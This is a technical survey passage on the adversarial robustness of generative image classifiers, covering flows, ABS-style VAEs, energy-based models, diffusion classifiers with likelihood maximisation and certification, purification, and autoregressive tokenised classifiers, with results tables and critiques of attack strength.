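*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) uses a flow as a classifier by giving each class its own Gaussian in the space of codes. All classes share one network, so the Jacobian determinant is the same for each and cancels when the class scores are compared. If the Gaussians have equal widths, the label is the class whose centre is nearest to the code. One forward pass gives the exact score for every class, so the inference gap is zero for all of them.

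A flow still computes the code with a feedforward network, and an attacker can move that network's output a long way, as with the encoder of a VAE. In a VAE, a search through the decoder may find a better code than the displaced one, but a search cannot find a better one in a flow, because only the displaced code generates the attacked image. Every wrong label from a flow is therefore a model failure by the definitions used here.

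### A nearly perfect model can still be fooled

Fetaya and colleagues proved that a generative classifier can fail to detect adversarial inputs even when the KL divergence between its model and the true distribution is tiny in both directions. The earlier counterexample by Gilmer and colleagues, with classes on two concentric spheres, didn't settle this. Those classes never overlap, so a model that makes mistakes gives some probability to impossible pairs of input and label, which makes one direction of the KL divergence infinite.

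Their theorem covers any choice of maximum divergence, minimum classifier confidence and maximum perturbation length. In enough dimensions, there is always a data distribution and a model that meet these requirements and still fail. For more than a third of inputs, an allowed perturbation turns a confident correct label into a confident wrong one. The true label stays the same, and the model's density at the new input is at least the median, so a detector that rejects improbable inputs will accept it.

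The proof constructs an example with two classes. Class 0 lies in a thin shell between radii 1 and 1 + Δ, except for a small share λ₁ inside the ball of radius 1. Class 1 lies between radii 2 and 3, except for an even smaller share λ₂ inside the same ball. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly but wrongly spreads the probability of class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

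Suppose there are 200 dimensions, with Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.1% and λ₂ = 0.001%.

- The inner ball takes up only 1/1.1²⁰⁰ of the larger ball's volume, or about one part in 190 million. The model therefore puts almost none of class 0 there, although the true share is 0.1%.
- This mistake adds only about 0.01 to the divergence for class 0, because so little of the data is affected.
- Inside the inner ball, class 0 is really 100 times as common as class 1, but the model considers class 1 about 1,900 times as likely.
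- Nearly half of all the data lies in the shell, at most 0.1 from the inner ball. If an attacker moves such a point inwards, the label flips and the model's density rises 1,900-fold.

KL divergence is an average over the data, so if it is small, the region where the model is confidently wrong must also be small. But an attacker looks for the worst point within reach, and in high dimensions a great deal of data can lie just outside a small region, because almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface.

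The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that digits or photographs have this geometry. It also doesn't show that training would produce this particular model rather than one with the correct λ₁, which would fit slightly better and resist the attack. Fetaya and colleagues leave open whether such vulnerability comes from the model or the data.

### A few nats out of thousands

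The experiments used a version of Glow, a flow for images. On CIFAR-10, maximum-likelihood training gave 3.47 bits per dimension. This measure is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of colour values, so lower is better. Each image has 3,072 values, so the total is about 7,390 nats (natural-log units) per image.

A model can gain at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the label. That is only 0.03% of this total, or 0.001 bits per dimension, too little to change more than the last digit of the 3.47. The model could gain just as much by predicting each colour value better by 0.00075 nats. But confidently favouring the wrong class can increase the loss without limit, so a model that can't reliably tell the classes apart does better by giving an image similar likelihoods under every class.

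Fetaya and colleagues tried two ways to make the class matter more. The reweighted version divides the image's log-likelihood by the number of dimensions and leaves the classification loss unscaled. The split version reserves a few of the code's coordinates for the class and gives them extra weight.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
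|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the split version was 27 percentage points more accurate, but its likelihood was worse by 0.06 bits per dimension, or about 128 nats per image. That exchange makes the maximum likelihood objective worse overall, because the label can contribute at most 2.3 nats to it. PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, showed a similar trade-off. Its accuracy rose from 25.5% with likelihood training to 85.8% with a heavily weighted classification loss, while its likelihood got worse. ABS had reached 54% on CIFAR-10 in its preliminary run, close to the plain flow's 56.8%, so inexact inference isn't needed to explain an accuracy that low.

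By the same arithmetic, an image need not look improbable under the wrong class. With ten classes, a log-likelihood 13.8 nats higher than under every other class is enough for 99.999% confidence. (Fetaya and colleagues give about 6, which is the figure in base-10 logarithms.) An image with a log-likelihood of −7,390 under "cat" could therefore have −7,404 under "dog", even for a classifier that is practically certain it is a cat. That difference of 14 nats is negligible on the scale used by Fetaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector, which rejects images above 4.0 bits per dimension. This threshold is roughly 1,000 nats worse than the average test image, yet more than a fifth of unaltered test images exceed it.

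### Attacks on the flow and its detector

Fetaya and colleagues attacked the classifiers with the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack and the gradient-free Boundary Attack. The L2 limits were 1.5 for MNIST and 33/255 (about 0.13) for CIFAR-10. They ran each attack both with and without adapting it to the detector. The adapted Carlini–Wagner attack adds a penalty for low likelihood. The adapted Boundary Attack treats "rejected" as an eleventh label, and starts from a real image of the target class because the detector would reject its usual starting point, random noise.

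The table gives the results for the reweighted model. Each cell shows the share of attacks that changed the label, then the share that both changed it and escaped detection.

| Data and attack | Ignoring the detector | Adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 100% / 0% | 100% / 17% |
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 82% / 43% | 0% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 97% / 0% | 99% / 6% |
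| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 100% / 67% | 100% / 100% |

The split model behaved much the same. (One of its entries, a 0% for the simplest Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, is probably a misprint, since the harder version reached 100%.)

The labels weren't robust on either dataset, so any protection came from the detector. On CIFAR-10 the detector gave no protection against the adapted Boundary Attack, even though it rejected a fifth of real photographs. Testing with only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have suggested that the detector worked well. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma hadn't used the Boundary Attack in their two-class CIFAR-10 tests.

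They describe their MNIST models as robust, which seems too generous. The adapted Boundary Attack failed every time, but the ordinary one got past the detector in 43% of cases, and an attacker who knows about the detector can still use it. The adapted attack probably failed because it gets stuck easily. It has to keep the image acceptable to the detector all the way from one digit to another, while the ordinary attack can pass through improbable images on the way.

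ABS kept 80% of its labels when the flow kept none, most likely because of its decoder. An ABS score depends on the pixel distance between the image and a reconstruction, which a small perturbation can change only by a limited amount. The flow's score depends on a distance between codes, and nothing limits how far the deep network that maps pixels to codes can move a code in response to a small perturbation. ABS was also harder to attack, which may account for part of the difference.

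### Blended photographs and busy backgrounds

Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions to see why the adapted Boundary Attack behaved so differently on the two datasets. On MNIST, the likelihood fell between the two digits, as it should, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, and the average blend was slightly more likely than a real photograph. This may be because blending softens contrast and fine texture, which tend to lower an image's likelihood. An attacker can then move gradually from one class to another without the detector rejecting any image along the way.

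They suspected that the cause was the amount of detail unrelated to the class. A person who knows that a digit is a 1 can guess most of its pixels, but a person who knows only that a photograph shows a cat can guess little about the pose, lighting or background. To test this, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, blurred to different degrees.

| Background | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
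|---|---|---|
| Black (ordinary MNIST) | 99% | 1.10 |
| Heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |

The sharp backgrounds add about 2,500 nats per image and hardly affect accuracy. But with them, blends of two images became as acceptable to the model as on CIFAR-10. The experiment is neat because it keeps the digits, and so the classification problem, the same. It would be stronger with attack results for the new images, which Fetaya and colleagues don't report.

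Three changes to the training helped little or not at all: replacing the Gaussians with distributions that penalise outliers less, allowing for mislabelled examples, and trying to combine the flow with a GAN.

### Invertible classifiers on ImageNet

Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues, in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, applied flows to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They designed their network to resemble ResNet-50, a standard discriminative classifier, but it needs about twice as much computation. An ABS-style search over 1,000 classes would need far more, with 8 million codes to score and 50,000 gradient steps to run for each image. Wiyatno and colleagues doubted that ABS could scale to many classes because each class needs its own VAE and gradient descent.

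The training loss has one term for modelling images well in general and another, weighted by β, for separating the classes.

| Weight β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary flow) | – | 2.59 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 |
| ∞ (class separation only) | 76.3% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – |

The networks in the table that classify best also model images worst. An image here has 150,528 values, while its label carries at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information. Raising β from 0 to 1 lowers an image's log-likelihood by about 180,000 nats. At the highest values of β in the table, the network still computes a likelihood for each class, but it has more or less become a discriminative classifier.

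Mackowiak and colleagues tested these models with a Carlini–Wagner attack that aimed for a chosen wrong class. The attack needed perturbations roughly twice as long as it did for ResNet-50 with no defence. It needed longer ones still when it also had to fool a likelihood-based detector, and the detector still partly worked. But they didn't run the Boundary Attack, which had defeated the CIFAR-10 detector after the Carlini–Wagner attack mostly failed, so their results, especially for the detector, may not hold.

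Generative classifiers were also expected to have better-calibrated confidence and to be more robust to image corruption. At β = 1, their confident predictions were wrong about 3.9 times as often as their stated confidence implied, compared with 6.8 times for ResNet-50. But they did no better than ResNet-50 on images corrupted by noise, blur, snow and the like, where their average error on the standard measure was between 83 and 99, depending on β, against 78.

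### Decoders that can draw the wrong class

A latent-variable classifier can have the same kind of fault, even with a perfect search, if its model of one class can generate images of another. Chen and colleagues checked for this in their two-class version of ABS after fooling it with the inversion attack. They had each VAE reconstruct the attacked threes and fives as well as it could. The VAE trained on one digit reconstructed the other badly with eight latent dimensions, but well with 32.

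In the earlier example of the ABS guarantee, the reconstruction distances were 6 for the rival class and 3 for the true class, and the safe radius was half the difference, 1.5. Suppose a more flexible decoder reduces these distances to 4 and 2.5. Both classes now fit the image better, but the safe radius falls to 0.75.

Holes in the latent space make this possible. Each class's decoder is trained only on the codes that the encoder assigns to images of that class, and nothing constrains its output for other codes. A search over all codes can end up in these holes, and a better optimiser will find them more reliably. Restarting the true class's search from the clean image's code wouldn't correct the error if the rival class's score is higher than the true class's maximum.

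Chen and colleagues tried to keep the search out of the holes. For ABS, they penalised codes that were unusual among the codes of training images, but this didn't make it significantly more robust. For Defense-GAN, they penalised codes whose coordinates didn't look like draws from a normal distribution, but the generator still produced shapes that belonged to no class. Holes evidently also occur at codes that look ordinary.

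They suggest limiting the decoder instead, for instance by choosing the number of latent dimensions to suit the data or by making codes sparse, but they left this for later work. This is easier for digits than for photographs. Eight numbers can describe a handwritten 3 fairly well but not a photograph of a cat on a sofa, so even the model for the true class would reconstruct the photograph badly. A decoder for cat photographs has to be flexible enough to reconstruct any cat without also being able to reconstruct dogs.

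In the thesis *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, Ju, who had worked with Wagner on E-ABS, proposes remedies for overpowered decoders. One method, combined with other extensions, took generative classifiers from simple digits to structured colour images. Another addresses the same problem on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The abstract reports both as progress but gives no figures, so it's hard to judge how much of the problem remains.

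### Pixel distance as a measure of similarity

Schott and colleagues compare an image with its reconstruction by squared pixel distance, which is another weakness that no search can remove. This distance works tolerably well for MNIST but can be badly misleading for photographs.

An image can be closer in L2 distance to a plain grey square than to a shifted copy of itself. For example, a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels might have vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternating between brightness 0.3 and 0.7. Moving the stripes sideways by two pixels changes every pixel by 0.4, so the L2 distance between the two images is 12.8. A plain grey square of brightness 0.5 differs from the original by 0.2 at every pixel, a distance of only 6.4. A model of tabby cats that draws the stripes slightly out of place could therefore score worse than a model of some other class that draws a smooth blur of the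 right colour.

The deep Bayes classifiers avoided this problem by comparing VGG features instead of pixels, which raised accuracy but let an attacker fool the feature network. Ju's thesis proposes a new similarity measure for complex images and reports that it brings a significant improvement. The thesis's last method uses discriminative networks to model the distribution of images with added noise, through randomised smoothing, a technique that classifies many noisy copies of an input. According to the abstract, this makes otherwise unprotected networks more robust.

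### Energy-based classifiers and adversarial training

Energy-based classifiers also need no search to label an image, and they reach high accuracy on photographs. The best-known design is the Joint Energy-Based Model, or JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues. It starts from an ordinary network with one output f(x)[y] per class and reads those outputs as unnormalised log-probabilities:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

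The constant Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is infeasible to compute. But it is the same for every class and every image, so the classifier can ignore it and pick the largest output after one forward pass, as a discriminative network does.

If the outputs for "cat" and "dog" are 5 and 2, the probability of "cat" is about 95% and the image's log-density is log(e⁵ + e²) = 5.05, minus log Z. If both outputs rise by 10, the log-density also rises by 10, but the probability of "cat" stays the same. The classifier doesn't use the log-density, its measure of how plausible the image is, to choose a label, so training on it can make the classifier more robust only indirectly, by changing the network's weights.

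*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets us see how much this contributes. Its method, dual adversarial training, starts with a classifier already trained on perturbed images in the usual way. It then continues that training and adds a generative task, in which the network learns to tell real images from ones that gradient steps have made to look real. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5. The last column is a standard measure of generated image quality, where lower is better.

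| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Image quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| SADA-JEM, a later refinement | 95.5% | 31.9% | 9.4 |
| Adversarial training alone | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.4 |
| Dual adversarial training, 40 generative steps | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.1 |
| Dual adversarial training, 50 generative steps | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.6 |

Adding the generative task to adversarial training changed robust accuracy by 0.02 points, so practically all of the 75.75% comes from adversarial training. Generating better images doesn't necessarily make a classifier more robust either, since SADA-JEM produces far better images than JEM but is less robust. JEM's 40.5% suggests that generative training can help somewhat on its own, though part of that benefit may arise because JEM, like adversarial training, trains on images altered by following the network's gradients.

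On ImageNet, with an L2 limit of 3, a ResNet-50 had 39.96% robust accuracy before and after the generative task was added, while its clean accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.3%. A larger network's robust accuracy rose from 33.4% to 56.4%, but the gain may be overstated because the baseline was trained against L∞ attacks but tested against L2 attacks. EGC, an energy-based classifier without adversarial training, generates good images and classifies 78.9% of clean images correctly, but only 13.6% under attack.

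Yin and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, their objective gives every realistic image the same density. The outputs then equal log p(y|x), the quantity a discriminative classifier would learn. In theory, then, their model, the most robust in this group, has no class likelihoods to compare.

For each class, *API-Net* (Dong, Liu and colleagues) searches for a small change to the image that makes an adversarially trained network most confident of that class, then compares the confidences. Dong and colleagues derive this method from a bound on the joint likelihood of image and label. The part of the bound that describes the image is the same for every class and doesn't affect the comparison, so here too the label depends only on a discriminative network.

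On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, API-Net kept 62.9% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps, compared with 47.3% for plain adversarial training. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same number of steps, their accuracies were 54.6% and 46.7%. Changing the attack therefore lowered API-Net's accuracy by 8 points and the plain network's by less than one. Both attacks only approximated the gradient through API-Net's search, so its remaining lead of 8 points could well shrink under a better attack.

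## Do diffusion and autoregressive classifiers fail in the same places?

A diffusion classifier that works directly on pixels has no learned encoder for an attacker to fool, and it averages over so many noise levels that its scores hardly vary from run to run. Most of its errors under attack therefore seem to come from the noise-predicting network. Latent diffusion classifiers and current autoregressive image classifiers first convert the image into codes or tokens, so an attacker can also target the encoder. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the encoding stage of either kind of classifier.

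### How a diffusion model classifies an image

A diffusion model is a network that learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and many such networks also take a class label as input. Huanran Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned one into a classifier for CIFAR-10. It scores an image x under a class y as follows:

1. Choose a noise level t and draw random noise ε, with one value for every value in the image.
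2. Mix the two into a noisy image, x_t = √α_t x + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the proportions.
3. Have the network predict the noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the label y.
4. Record the squared distance between the predicted noise and the actual noise.
5. Repeat for the other noise levels and average the errors.

The classifier does this for every class and picks the one with the lowest average error. The right label helps because a network that knows it is looking at a cat can more easily tell whiskers from noise. The average is also a version of the ELBO:

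$$\log p(x|y) \ge -\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\varepsilon\|_2^2\big] + C$$

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction and w_t is the weight of noise level t. With 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, classifying one image takes 10,000 runs of the network. Chen and colleagues measured about 10 seconds per image, compared with 0.01 seconds for an ordinary classifier. Using fewer noise levels barely affected accuracy on clean images but considerably lowered it under attack.

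The same team later reduced the sampling noise with less computation by using the same noisy images for every class. Suppose the errors for "cat" and "dog" are 60.0 and 60.3 with one draw of noise, and 45.0 and 45.3 with another. The error for "cat" is 0.3 lower whenever both classes share a draw, but if "cat" gets the first draw and "dog" the second, the error for "dog" is 14.7 lower. With shared noise, eight noise levels were enough to preserve accuracy on CIFAR-10.

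### What happens to the three stages

The latent variables of a diffusion model are the noisy versions of the image, and its "encoder" is the fixed process that adds the noise. This process can't amplify a perturbation, so if an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of 1.4, every noisy version moves by at most 1.4. A shift of 1.4 is almost undetectable at a noise level of 10, but at a level of 0.1 it is 14 times the noise level. The classifier is therefore more exposed at low noise levels, where the image is also clearest.

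A fixed encoding recipe has no amortisation gap, because the method offers no better codes to choose. The approximation gap remains, and it may differ between classes. An attacker can also mislead the noise-predicting network, which is an ordinary feedforward network. A misclassification can be an inference failure, if the bound falls further short of the likelihood for the true class than for another class, or a model failure, if the model's exact likelihoods rank the classes wrongly. Chen and colleagues found that prediction errors on attacked images were far larger than they should have been, and suggested both explanations without deciding between them.

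One of their baselines counts against the first explanation. SBGC, a classifier by Zimmermann and colleagues, also uses a diffusion-type model but computes the likelihood by numerical integration instead of using the bound. It labels 95% of clean images correctly but none under attack. Exact likelihoods gave normalising flows no protection either. The two diffusion classifiers use different networks, which could account for some of the difference, but averaging over noise may well protect the scores more than the loose bound harms them.

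Chen and colleagues also analysed an ideal diffusion model, one with the lowest possible error on a given set of images. Its classifier amounts to a soft form of nearest neighbour, since it compares the input with a weighted average of the stored images in each class. It kept 100% accuracy under attack, which they take as support for the approach. But the stored images include the test images with their correct labels, so an attacked photograph is very close to its own original. By the nearest-neighbour guarantee, it is safe up to half the distance to the closest image of another class. The result is therefore weak evidence about the robustness of a model that has never seen the test image.

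To save computation, latent diffusion models compress the image with an autoencoder and do all the noising and denoising on the compressed code. A classifier built on one scores the code and never checks it against the pixels. If an attacker changes a cat image so that its code lies among the codes of dogs, using more noise samples won't help, and the classifier doesn't search through the decoder to correct the code. The CIFAR-10 classifiers described here work on pixels, so their results don't test this weakness.

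### Moving the image towards higher likelihood

The plain diffusion classifier kept only 35.9% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255. To improve it, Chen and colleagues added an optimisation step, likelihood maximisation, which changes the image before classification:

1. Pick one random noise level and one draw of noise.
2. Measure the network's prediction error without giving it a label, since the true label is unknown.
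3. Move the image in the direction that lowers this error, but never further than 8/255 from the input in any colour value.
4. Do this five times, then classify the result.

They call the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). Its optimiser changes the image itself, as did the VAE defence of Yang and colleagues, which raised an image's ELBO, whereas ABS searches over a code. If the limit on the size of the change is too small, the image stays adversarial, and if it is too large, the image can turn into another class.

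The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column shows accuracy under StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing colour values directly.

| Classifier | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| Optimisation step, then an ordinary network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
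| Adversarially trained for L∞ | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarially trained for L2 | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| SBGC | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% |

The diffusion classifier does far better under the L2 limit partly because that limit is much stricter. A change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 colour values has an L2 length of 1.74, over three times the 0.5 allowed in the other column. (JEM's 26.4% is also well below the 40.5% that Yin and colleagues reported for it at the same L2 limit, so these figures depend a good deal on the evaluation.)

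An appendix separates the effect of the optimisation from that of its randomness. In a slower version, each step averages the error over all noise levels instead of using one picked at random. Each cell gives accuracy at the L∞ limit, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Optimisation step | Followed by an ordinary network | Followed by the diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 35.9% (93.6%) |
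| Averaged over noise levels | 2.3% (95.0%) | 73.2% (93.2%) |
| One random noise level per step | 71.7% (87.9%) | 80.1% (88.2%) |

Optimisation adds 37 points for the diffusion classifier and the extra randomness adds only another 7, whereas nearly all of an ordinary network's protection comes from the randomness. Chen and colleagues explain that optimisation makes the image more likely under the diffusion model, which helps a classifier that uses the same model but does little for a different network. They argue that the randomness smooths out small peaks in the classifier's output and doesn't merely obstruct the attack.

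The 80.1% is higher than the headline 75.7% because the headline version uses a faster network that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once, which cuts the time per image from 9.9 seconds to 1.4. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival method that cleans images, reports that RDC needs several hundred times as much computation as that method.

### How hard did the attacks try?

Backpropagating through likelihood maximisation requires second derivatives and a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack with BPDA's approximate gradients. They then checked the result in several ways:

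- With the true gradient, a version with one optimisation step kept 69.5%, against 69.9% under BPDA. The difference is two images out of 512.
- An attack that also tried to keep the image's likelihood high, so that the optimiser would leave it alone, left 77.5%.
- On 64 images, averaging the attack over one, five or ten noise draws left 68.75% each time.
- Gradients of the diffusion classifier from different noise draws were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

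The most convincing check was to retrain the fast network to predict labels directly, with the standard classification loss, and keep the rest of the procedure. The same attacks then reduced its accuracy to 0%. So the noise and the architecture alone don't stop the attacks, and the robustness depends on training the network to remove noise. The 2.3% in the ablation is also reassuring, because it means BPDA could get through the averaged optimisation step when an ordinary network followed it.

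Other results are less reassuring. The feature-matching attack that had defeated the VAE classifier GBZ left RDC with 90.0% accuracy, slightly more than its 89.9% on clean images. Since it had no effect, the attack was probably a bad one. The bending attack also left the diffusion classifier's accuracy unchanged, although it almost completely defeated the adversarially trained models. The diffusion classifier may really be immune to this attack, or the attack's optimiser may have had no useful gradient.

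The exact-gradient test also covers only one optimisation step, while RDC takes five. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent attack on RDC that uses exact gradients through all five steps. Newer tools should make such an attack easier. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers exact gradients for iterative, randomised defences, and describes these defences as particularly susceptible once the attacker has those gradients.

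RDC also did well on two other datasets, but the samples were small. On 128 CIFAR-100 images it kept 53.1%, against 42.7% for the best adversarially trained model tested. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, it kept 58.4% against 56.6%, a lead of four or five images.

### What certificates add

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Huanran Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves part of the robustness that diffusion classifiers show to small L2 perturbations. Each class score is an average over Gaussian noise around the image. A small change to the image shifts the noise distribution slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. The average can therefore change only gradually, even if the network is erratic at individual points.

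This argument alone gives small radii. It can never certify more than an L2 distance of 0.39, and the average in practice was 0.156, because it assumes that the scores change at the maximum rate all the way along the perturbation. To get larger radii, the team used randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input many times and takes a vote. If the noise has width σ, the right class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B, then no perturbation shorter than

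$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the outcome. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, 97.7% of votes for the right class and 2.3% for the runner-up, the two terms are 2 and −2 and the radius is 0.5.

Each vote requires classifying a noisy image, which the original diffusion classifier can't do well. Chen and colleagues derived two new scores for noisy images. For the better one, the classifier denoises the image once, without a label, to get a reference. It then adds more noise, denoises again under each class, and picks the class whose results stay closest to the reference. The other score is a more exact bound on the noisy image's likelihood, but it classified worse. With 100 noise levels, it certified 35.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 50.8% for the first score. Chen and colleagues suspect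 that the second score weights the noise levels poorly and that the first benefits from implicit averaging.

| Certified accuracy | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DensePure (denoise, then an ordinary network) | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, diffusion classifier | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

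The guarantee for ABS assumed a perfect latent search, but this one covers the program as it runs, including its sampling. It holds against any attack within the radius, apart from a small chance of statistical error in counting the votes.

The certificates don't support RDC's 75.7%, because they apply to the smoothed classifier rather than RDC, and only to L2 perturbations shorter than the maximum of 1.74 that an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. Certifying one image also takes 100 million runs of the network (10,000 votes × 1,000 noise levels × 10 classes). The paper gives a total of one billion, which doesn't match its formula. Shared noise and early elimination of unlikely classes cut the computation about tenfold on CIFAR-10 and a thousandfold on ImageNet.

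### Purification and the dispute over randomness

Much of the evidence about diffusion models and adversarial attacks concerns purification rather than classification by comparing class scores. A purifier adds noise to the input, removes it with the diffusion model, and passes the resulting image to an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues observed that the purifier didn't turn attacked images into images of another class, but that it left enough of the perturbation to mislead the classifier.

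The best-known purifier, DiffPure, reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual L∞ limit in 2022. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that two teams with better gradients later measured about 46%, and that a third, which also controlled the randomness, measured 16.8%.

Liu and Wei tested where the measured robustness came from and found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, from an L2 distance of 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purifiers rarely restore the clean input and mostly smooth the perturbation into a consistent direction. It adds that diffusion purifiers change even clean images so much that BPDA is poorly suited to them.

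The purifier's own random draws had about 170 times as much influence on its output as the perturbation did. So Liu and Wei fixed the random seed and let the attacker use it:

| Purifier and attack | Seed unknown | Seed unknown, attack averaged over draws | Seed known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

They regard the last column as the true robustness and attribute it to compression. With the seed fixed, the purifier shrinks the region around an image, which makes perturbations smaller. The system is more robust when the purifier shrinks them more. On CIFAR-10, light purification shrank small perturbations to 55% of their length and left 0.1% accuracy, while heavy purification shrank them to 20% and left 35.3%.

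They call the rest gradient masking and argue that averaging over draws (EOT) doesn't remove it. An averaged attack targets the purifier's average behaviour, but the test uses a single draw, so in effect the perturbation has to transfer to that draw. The averaged attack's direction correlated at only 0.17 with the best direction for the test draw.

The masking label may be too strong. The best attack directions for two different seeds had a correlation of only 0.08. If the directions for all seeds are spread evenly, no single direction can have an average correlation with them above √0.08, or about 0.29. An attacker who doesn't know the seed would then be limited to a direction that works only weakly across seeds, even with perfect gradients. That is real protection against a single attempt, though less against repeated attempts. But 0.29 is well above 0.17, so stronger averaged attacks should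 push the 59.3% down further. How much of the randomness to count as robustness depends on whether the attacker can learn or control the seed, and researchers haven't agreed on that.

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) write that adaptive attacks have exposed purifiers' reliance on randomness as a vulnerability, and they cite the 2023 RDC paper among the evidence. They raise a similar objection to *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), which trains small classifiers on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model without adversarial training. The method's robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over noise. In their own test with the noise held fixed, such features were more robust than an ordinary network's against small perturbations but not competitive with adversarial training. Their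 objection to classifiers that compare likelihoods is the amount of computation required.

That distinction is reasonable, because one draw of noise largely decides a purifier's output, whereas a diffusion classifier averages over so many draws that its gradients hardly vary. Fixing the seed should make little difference to the plain diffusion classifier. RDC's optimisation step is more sensitive to the seed because it uses only five random draws. RDC still kept 73.2% without that extra randomness, so randomness probably explains only a small part of its result, unless the attack on the less random version was also too weak.

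Even careful attacks on purifiers can stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) attacked purifiers for AI agents that read web pages, using exact gradients through every denoising step and averaging over noise draws. Continuing the attack to 180 iterations on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. On ten pages, two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35% under perturbations of up to half the brightness range, another sign that the attack was too weak.

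### Autoregressive classifiers and their tokenisers

An autoregressive model splits an input into a sequence of pieces, or tokens, and predicts each from the ones before it. The chain rule of probability then gives the likelihood exactly:

$$\log p(x|y) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(x_l\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{l-1},y)$$

Every variable in this formula is part of the input, so the classifier doesn't have to search for a latent code. It already has all the tokens and can compute all the terms for a class in one pass. For text, or for a model that predicts raw pixels, the inference gap is zero and any error is a model failure, as with a normalising flow.

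Current image models predict an encoding of the image rather than raw pixels. The visual autoregressive (VAR) classifier of Yi-Chung Chen, Inouye and Gao uses a tokeniser, in which an encoder network turns the image into features and a quantiser replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. This produces 680 tokens, ordered from a coarse version of the image to a fine one. The classifier computes the exact likelihood of those tokens, but doesn't score the many other token sequences that would decode to practically the same picture.

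That choice is unstable. When the team added slight random noise to the features, 69% of the tokens changed, and so did the class scores, though the decoded images looked the same. To address this, the team added a sampling stage that applies noise to the features several times and sums the likelihoods of the resulting token sequences. With ten samples, accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, rose from 83.3% to 88.3%. No one had attacked these images, so the five-point gain probably reflects how often the tokeniser's single token sequence was a poor one. After additional training to make the model use the label more, sampling improved accuracy by only about one point.

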